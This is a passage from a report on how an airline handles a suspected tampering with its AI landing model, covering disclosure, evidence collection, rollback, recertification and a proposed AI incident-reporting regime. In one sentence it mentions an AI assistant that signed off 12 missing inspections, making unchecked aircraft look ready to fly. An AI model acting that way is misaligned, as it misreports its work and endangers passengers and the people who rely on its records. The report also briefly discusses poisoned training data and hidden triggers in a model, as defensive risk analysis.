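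| Other operators with the release (amber) | Release number, possible effect, interim action and a contact | How to trigger the error |
| Airlines in general (green) | Advice to check for similar suppliers and signing systems | Which aircraft are still affected |
| Passengers and press (clear) | Why flights are late, and that crews are landing without the function | Technical details of the weakness |

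The more recipients a message has, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), a message to five recipients would leak with a probability of about 5%, and a message to 40 with a probability of about 33%. An airline should therefore send a large group only what it could tolerate becoming public. In this case, that includes the instruction to stop using release 4.2, which is the part that protects people.

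The value of secrecy depends on who already knows the information. The intruder in the supplier's server knows about the break-in, so hiding it from other airlines would mainly keep them from protecting themselves. But anyone who knew the pattern of the white markings could copy it with paint, so the airline should give the exact pattern only to the supplier and the authorities. It should tell other operators which runway and lighting conditions are affected.

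An airline may not know who else has the release, but the supplier does and should warn them all at the same time. If the supplier refuses or is slow, the authority can reach the other operators, if necessary through an airworthiness directive. The airline can also post a warning through the Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group where airlines share threat intelligence. Reynolds describes its members as active but complains that the information airlines get from federal agencies is often late and inconsistent. An airline that notifies only its regulator shouldn't assume that the warning will reach others the same day.

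Legal protection can make companies more willing to share. Mascellino notes that an American programme can protect information from disclosure when companies give it to CISA voluntarily. For aircraft with both military and civil uses, EASA advises removing sensitive information before reporting through the civil system. Neither measure helps if operators can no longer work out what to do from the redacted report, so someone from flight operations should read it before it goes out.

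Secrecy should also have an end date. The airline and the supplier could agree to publish more once every affected operator has a repaired release, or sooner if anyone sees an attack that uses the weakness. Otherwise, a supplier embarrassed by the break-in could cite security as a reason to keep the matter quiet indefinitely.

### A proposal for 24-hour notices from AI developers

Part-IS puts its reporting duty on aviation organisations, so a company that only trains models may have no duty to report beyond its contracts. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to notify a US government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The notice would briefly describe the events, their effects and what the developer had done about them.

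Under the proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system. This is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risks to national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if a developer has claimed that its system can't help a novice attack an electricity substation, and finds someone using it for that purpose, the developer would have to report this even if the attack fails. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require developers to improve their safeguards.

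Ortega bases the deadline on those in other hazardous fields. US airlines notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, laboratories report some escapes of modified organisms within 24 hours, and nuclear plants report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. A crashed aircraft or spilled sample is usually easier to recognise than gradual misuse of an AI system, which weakens the comparison. Ortega accepts that developers may struggle to understand an incident within a day and may need to consult experts first, but argues that the agency may need an early warning to limit the harm.

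Some of the most serious objections appear in the proposal itself. Developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable events. To counter this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. The proposal doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download, or how actively developers must look for incidents. Since the 24 hours begin at discovery, a developer that monitors its systems poorly could go months without having to report an incident.

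Industry might add objections like those it raised over CIRCIA. According to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026), companies complained that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, that the reports would collect sensitive information from victims, and that the rule did too little to align with existing duties. These comments concerned a different law, but a trigger as broad as "any event" that weakens a claim could also produce too many minor reports. Ortega answers that most events wouldn't affect any claim about national security. That is plausible only if the claims are written narrowly, which conflicts with the remedy of insisting on broad ones.

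The proposal wouldn't have helped the fictional airline, because a landing model is not a general-purpose system. But a regulator could use the same trigger for notification. Suppose the landing model's approval rests partly on evidence that only the supplier can sign a release. Discovering the break-in would weaken that claim, so the supplier would have to notify the authority immediately, without waiting for proof that anyone had altered release 4.2.

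## Preserving evidence, repairing the system and returning it to service

By Thursday, engineers at the fictional airline have copied the landing model's file from 20 of the 26 aircraft that carry release 4.2. Maintenance staff would rather have spent those hours loading an earlier release and returning the aircraft to service. The security team wants the suspect files, memory and logs left untouched until they have been copied, because a reload can overwrite all three. After an accident, safety investigators may also have a legal claim to the equipment that takes priority over both teams' wishes.

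### Who gets the equipment first

Under the EU's accident investigation law, Regulation 996/2010, investigators control the flight recorders and can remove parts for examination. Everyone involved must preserve documents, material and recordings. American rules make the operator responsible for preserving the aircraft and its records until the NTSB takes custody. These duties arise after accidents and certain serious events, so they probably don't cover the fictional Monday, when all nine flights landed normally. If an aircraft had run off the side of the runway, they would apply, and the airline should ask the lead investigator before copying any files, because switching on a computer can change what is in its memory.

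Investigators usually need only the aircraft involved in an incident. According to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025), a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark on 30 October 2025 pitched down without pilot input and diverted to Tampa. Components from that aircraft went to their manufacturers for testing and possible data recovery, and airlines later repaired thousands of other A320s.

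A security team can divide a fleet in a similar way. It can keep the complete landing computer from one or two aircraft as evidence, fit spares in their place and take only copies from the rest. NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, SP 1800-41, has a scenario in which a file from an infected USB drive takes over an operator's display panel. The team stops the conveyor but leaves the computers on to preserve their memory. It then fits a spare panel, loads a validated backup and restarts production while specialists still examine the infected workstations. The fictional airline would have to check its spares first, because a landing computer in the storeroom may also contain release 4.2.

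Often only the manufacturer has the equipment to read a unit's memory. If the manufacturer's failings may have contributed to the incident, the airline should make and seal a copy of the memory before sending the unit away, or send someone to watch the work.

### What to collect, and in what order

In NIST IR 8428, their guide to investigating incidents on industrial equipment, Salfati and Pease advise collecting first whatever is likely to disappear first. Their general order starts with the processor's cache, network data and memory, continues with temporary files and hard drives, and ends with remote logs and archives. They would change it if valuable data elsewhere were about to be lost. For a landing model on a parked aircraft, the order might be:

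| Order | Evidence | What can destroy it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the running computer, if engineers can read it safely | Switching off the power | Malicious code that was never saved as a file |
| 2 | Recorded inputs and outputs, such as camera images and the guidance the model gave | Newer recordings | Whether the model's answers fit what the camera saw |
| 3 | Flight data | Further flying | What the aircraft and crew did, and when |
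| 4 | Model file and its hash | A reload | Whether this copy differs from the others |
| 5 | Configuration, including the monitor's software version | A reload or reset | Whether something around the model changed |
| 6 | Update records: loading logs, work orders and the signing server's logs | An intruder, or routine deletion | Who loaded which file, and where it came from |

If a crew is waiting to reload the model, investigators should collect its file and configuration first. Flight data can also be urgent, because a recorder typically keeps only the last 25 hours. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day overwrites the data from a landing after two and a half days. The update records come last only because they are on the ground, where other staff can collect them at the same time. Salfati and Pease recommend collecting logs of remote access early in an investigation, because intruders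 often delete or alter them.

Some malware exists only in memory and doesn't survive a restart. Salfati and Pease point out that this suits attackers on industrial equipment, which rarely restarts. Aircraft often lose power overnight, so such malware and the evidence of it might be gone by morning. A satellite operator risks the same loss when resetting a computer, and a slow radio link makes it harder to copy the evidence first. Sending a 200-megabyte model file to the ground at one megabit a second takes about 27 minutes, or three passes of ten minutes each. The operator should therefore download the short logs and the file's hash first.

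Salfati and Pease recommend testing collection tools on a laboratory copy before connecting them to working equipment. A local engineer should witness the collection, and someone should photograph the screens. The team gives each item a hash, records everyone who handles it (the chain of custody) and works only on copies. Salfati and Pease accept that restoring a system quickly is sometimes better than preserving it as evidence. This is a good reason to collect as much data as possible during normal operation, when there is no pressure to return the aircraft to service.

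The airline should copy the file from all 26 aircraft, even though the first 20 copies are identical. An attacker might have altered the file on only one aircraft, which would have to be one of the six that engineers haven't copied yet. If the attacker was equally likely to pick any of the 26, the first 20 copies had a 23% chance of missing the altered file.

Evidence can also protect staff from being wrongly blamed. In another of NIST's scenarios, a production line repeatedly makes the wrong product when nobody is at the factory. Camera footage shows an operator touching the control panel, and management gives them a written warning. Recordings of remote sessions later show that an intruder had changed the setting through a stolen account. An airline could just as easily blame the engineer who last loaded the model.

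### The Part-IS recovery rules

Point IS.I.OR.220(c) of Part-IS requires an organisation to have measures for recovering from incidents. These must enable the organisation to remove the condition that caused the incident, or limit it to a tolerable level, and to bring the affected systems to a safe state within a recovery time it has already defined.

A system can reach a safe state before it returns to full service. For the fictional airline, a safe state could mean that the model is off on all 26 aircraft and every flight has a plan to land without it. The airline might allow itself 12 hours to reach that state but set no deadline for switching the model back on, because a short deadline would pressure staff to reload it before anyone had shown that the file was clean.

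EASA expects the recovery procedure to list the assets needed for safe operation, what they depend on, the priority actions, the resources and the recovery times, which should be shorter for more critical assets. If an attack disabled several systems at once, the fictional airline might restore its messages to crews first, then the list of software on each aircraft, then the maintenance records. It would restore the landing model last, because crews can usually land without it.

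Recovery may leave the airline with more risk than usual for a while, and the same rule on documented acceptance applies as for emergency measures during containment. The record could be short:

> The landing model is off on 26 aircraft, so we expect more diversions in fog. Dispatchers will add fuel and avoid destinations with no other precise landing aid. The accountable manager accepts this for 30 days. The decision will be reviewed immediately if a second landing aid fails at any main destination.

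EASA's guidance covers organisations that learn of an incident from someone else and may have no recovery plan that fits it. They usually have to write a specific plan and get the competent authority's approval. The fictional airline learned of the break-in from its supplier, so it should ask the authority about this requirement in its first telephone call. It should also check the December 2025 revision of the guidance.

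### Rollback, reinstallation, retraining or removal

The airline can return to release 4.1, install a verified copy of release 4.2, wait for a retrained model or do without the function.

| Repair | What would show that it is clean | What it leaves exposed | When it needs design approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to 4.1 | A matching hash, recorded before the break-in and kept away from the signing server | Faults that 4.2 corrected, and any poisoned training data the two releases share | If the approved design no longer permits 4.1 |
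| Verified copy of 4.2 | An identical file that the supplier rebuilds on clean computers from a protected checkpoint | Anything wrong with the release before the supplier signed it | Normally not, because the design stays the same |
| Retraining | Traceable data, a clean training system and a new set of tests | Mistakes the old model didn't make | Usually |
| Removal | A check that the model is off and that nothing else uses its output | Weaknesses in the fallback | For permanent removal; the minimum equipment list may cover a temporary one |

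Whether the evidence supports a rollback depends on when the break-in began. If the attacker entered the signing server in March and the supplier released 4.1 in April, 4.1 is suspect too. A rollback may also be illegal. If a regulator had ordered airlines to install 4.2 to correct an unsafe condition, the fictional airline couldn't return to 4.1 unless the regulator approved another way to correct it.

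None of these repairs closes the route the attacker used. In NIST's scenario with the stolen account, the team resets the controller, installs a known-good program and compares checksums. This work requires an outage of about four hours. But the intruder changed only a setting, so a checksum of the program can't reveal the attack. Disabling the account and adding stronger login checks does more to prevent a repeat. For release 4.2, the equivalent is to rebuild the signing server and replace its keys before anyone signs another file.

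The NIST scenarios are simulated attacks on a small laboratory production line. NIST assumes that the factory manages changes properly but does not demonstrate how. On an aircraft, managing the change can take longer than loading the file.

### Why retraining may change the design

EU rules class design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness, and a suitably approved design organisation can often approve it. Major changes normally need EASA's approval.

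Retraining may not be a minor change, even though it only changes numbers in a file and leaves the program that runs the model the same. Even deleting a few hundred poisoned images from the training data could change the model's answers for unrelated scenes. EASA's guidance on classifying changes makes an exception for critical software if the change only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. But a model may contain millions of weights that work together, so checking the range of each one reveals little about how the model will behave.

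In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its proposals for AI trustworthiness, which treat the training data and training process as part of the evidence for a machine-learned model. Developers would have to show that the data represent the conditions in which the function will operate, and that the trained model meets its requirements. Once a retrained model is installed, the old evidence describes the model it replaced. The proposals were not binding when EASA published them, so before retraining begins, the design approval holder should ask EASA how it would classify the change.

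Retraining is a poor choice for the first week because testing the retrained model could take a long time. It may still be the only lasting repair if the training data are poisoned. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a dangerous error on fewer than one approach in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 representative test approaches without such an error. Even then, they could miss a hidden trigger that never appears in the tests.

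### The A320 recall of November 2025

A recall of Airbus A320-family aircraft shows how quickly airlines can roll back software when there is no attacker. On 28 November 2025, 29 days after the JetBlue event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem was in the elevator and aileron computer, which sends commands to the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. EASA attributes the weakness to a software update. In its preliminary assessment, Airbus described the software design as a possible contributing factor, so regulators acted before the investigation had established the cause.

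The recall involved about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet according to industry sources cited in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), an emergency airworthiness directive issued the same day, classed computers with the L104 standard as affected and those with L103+ as serviceable. Hepher (2025) reported in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* that airlines had to do the work before an aircraft's next flight, unless that flight was to a repair base.

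According to industry sources cited in Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025), about two-thirds of the aircraft needed only a return to the previous software, but hundreds might need new hardware. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) allowed three work-hours per aircraft, so the roughly 4,000 software repairs come to about 12,000 work-hours. Airlines shared this work between many bases, and Particle.news' *Most Airbus A320s Back in Service After Software Fix* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were soon left to repair. About 545 aircraft in the United States needed the work, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that airlines there appeared to have avoided major disruption.

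The American order, described by the FAA (2026), also prohibited airlines from installing affected computers on certain aircraft. The fictional airline needs a similar ban for the spare computers in its storeroom. Otherwise an engineer who replaces a broken landing computer next month could put release 4.2 back on an aircraft.

The A320 rollback was easier than one after an attack would be, because the previous version was available for most aircraft and nobody had reason to suspect it had been tampered with. The fictional airline can't load version 4.1 until the supplier has shown that the file is genuine. But its aircraft can fly with the landing model switched off, while an A320 needs its flight-control computers.

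Temporary arrangements can also last longer than expected. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive and offers airlines alternative methods of compliance. It took effect on 22 July 2026, almost eight months after the recall. If the fictional airline accepts a rollback's extra risk for 30 days, it may have to renew that decision several times.

### How long the fictional fleet would take

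Suppose the supplier shows on Thursday evening that release 4.1 is genuine, and the approved design still permits it. The airline has four two-person maintenance crews working eight-hour night shifts at its main base. Each aircraft needs an hour to copy evidence, an hour to load the release, and an hour for testing and paperwork.

| Plan | Hours per aircraft | Aircraft per night | Nights for 26 aircraft |
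|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, load and test in one visit | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Copy beforehand, then load and test | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| The same, but with only two trusted loading devices, each in use for the full 2 hours | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Collecting evidence takes one of the three hours a crew spends on each aircraft. It doubles the number of nights needed, because a crew can finish four two-hour jobs in an eight-hour shift but only two three-hour jobs. The airline avoids most of this delay by copying files while it waits for the supplier. By Thursday, only six aircraft still need their files copied, and the crews can fit them into the second night.

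The full three-hour job takes six work-hours per aircraft, twice Airbus's allowance. The estimate assumes that every aircraft is at the main base on its scheduled night and that nothing goes wrong. Salfati and Pease advise staff to expect that a restored system may fail, so the crews should finish and test one aircraft before starting on the others. If the aircraft couldn't fly without the model, four crews working around the clock could finish all 26 in about 21 hours.

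### Sound aircraft with suspect records

An aircraft needs trustworthy records as well as sound parts. EU and American rules require airlines to record inspections, compliance with airworthiness directives and the remaining life of certain components. If a landing-gear part must come off after 20,000 landings, for example, nobody can tell by looking at it whether it has made 12,000 or 21,000. If an attacker may have changed the recorded number, the airline can't show that the part is within its limit, and the aircraft may have to stay on the ground even if nothing is wrong with it.

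One false entry by an attacker can put every record in doubt if the airline can't tell which others the attacker changed. The AI assistant that signed off 12 missing inspections caused the opposite problem by making unchecked aircraft look ready to fly.

In a third NIST scenario, an intruder uses a stolen account to copy a factory's production data. The team builds a new database from a backup while a copy in the cloud keeps the service running. An airline could restore its maintenance database in the same way if an intruder had only copied data. If the intruder had altered records, the airline would also have to identify a backup made before the first alteration, and the false entries may have been copied to the cloud automatically.

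Suppose the attacker had access for nine days, and the airline has a trustworthy backup from the day before the access began. Each of its 40 aircraft produces six entries a day, so staff have to check and re-enter 2,160 entries from signed work cards and onboard logs. At five minutes an entry, this takes 180 hours, or 18 hours each for ten people. If the work cards exist only in the same database, the airline may have to repeat inspections or replace parts whose history it can't prove. A daily hash of each aircraft's records, stored on a separate system, would let it approve the unaltered records first.

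The repair of the landing model also needs a trustworthy record, which should list the file, its hash, the loading device and the engineer. If the record still lists release 4.2, the next engineer could load that suspect release again, believing it to be the correct one.

### Signing the release

The airline must decide separately whether each aircraft may fly and whether its crew may use the landing model. If a signature for the model is missing, the aircraft can usually fly with the model off.

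| Before the model returns to use | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Security:** the attacker can no longer use the same route | Supplier's report on the rebuilt server and new keys, and the airline's own checks | Head of security |
| **Security:** evidence is safe and nobody else has a claim to the equipment | Copies from every aircraft, custody records and any investigator's consent | Head of security |
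| **Airworthiness:** the design permits this release, and no affected spares are available for use | Design approval holder's written confirmation and a storeroom check | Continuing airworthiness manager |
| **Airworthiness:** this aircraft has the right file, and the model, monitor and fallback work | Hash read with trusted equipment, test results and loading record | Authorised engineer at the maintenance organisation |
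| **Operations:** crews and dispatchers know which aircraft may use the model | Bulletin and updated flight-planning data | Head of flight operations |
| **Risk:** the safety case and the security risk assessment agree | Both updated documents, with the same list of assumptions | Safety manager and head of security |
| **Risk:** any remaining extra risk has an owner and an end date | Signed acceptance | Accountable manager |

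The continuing airworthiness manager can't sign for security, and the head of security can't release an aircraft to fly. If the airline suspects that an attacker can alter its electronic signatures, the signatories should use paper until security staff have checked the signature system.

Salfati and Pease recommend closer supervision for a period after an incident, because nobody can be completely certain that it is over. The fictional airline could compare the model's guidance with the instrument landing system on the first 300 landings, and switch the model off across the fleet if the two differ by more than two metres. The 26 aircraft make 300 landings in about three days. A file that gives wrong guidance at random on one landing in 100 has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in that time. If the file gives wrong guidance only in fog, three clear days wouldn't reveal it, so the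 supervision should also continue until the fleet has landed in a range of weather and light.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A security risk assessment lists what attackers might do, how likely they are to succeed and what the effects would be. Before the break-in, the fictional airline's versions of both documents were based on the assumption that only the supplier could sign a release. The security team now has to raise its estimate of the likelihood of a forged release and add a safeguard, such as comparing each new file's hash with one from a second source outside the supplier's signing system.

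The safety manager then replaces the old assumption in the safety case with the new check and the evidence that it works. The manager also corrects the claim that the model and its monitor fail independently, because the same server may have signed both. If the supplier introduces separate signing systems, the airline can strengthen that claim again.

If the second source is unavailable, the new check could delay an urgent correction for days while aircraft fly with a known fault. Under Part-IS, a security measure must not create a new unacceptable safety risk, so the two teams have to agree on how long a correction may wait and what crews should do in the meantime. EASA's rules also require the airline to inform affected staff of the results of its risk assessment, and to tell other organisations about the risks it shares with them. In the fictional case, those organisations include the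 operator that leases the 27th aircraft.
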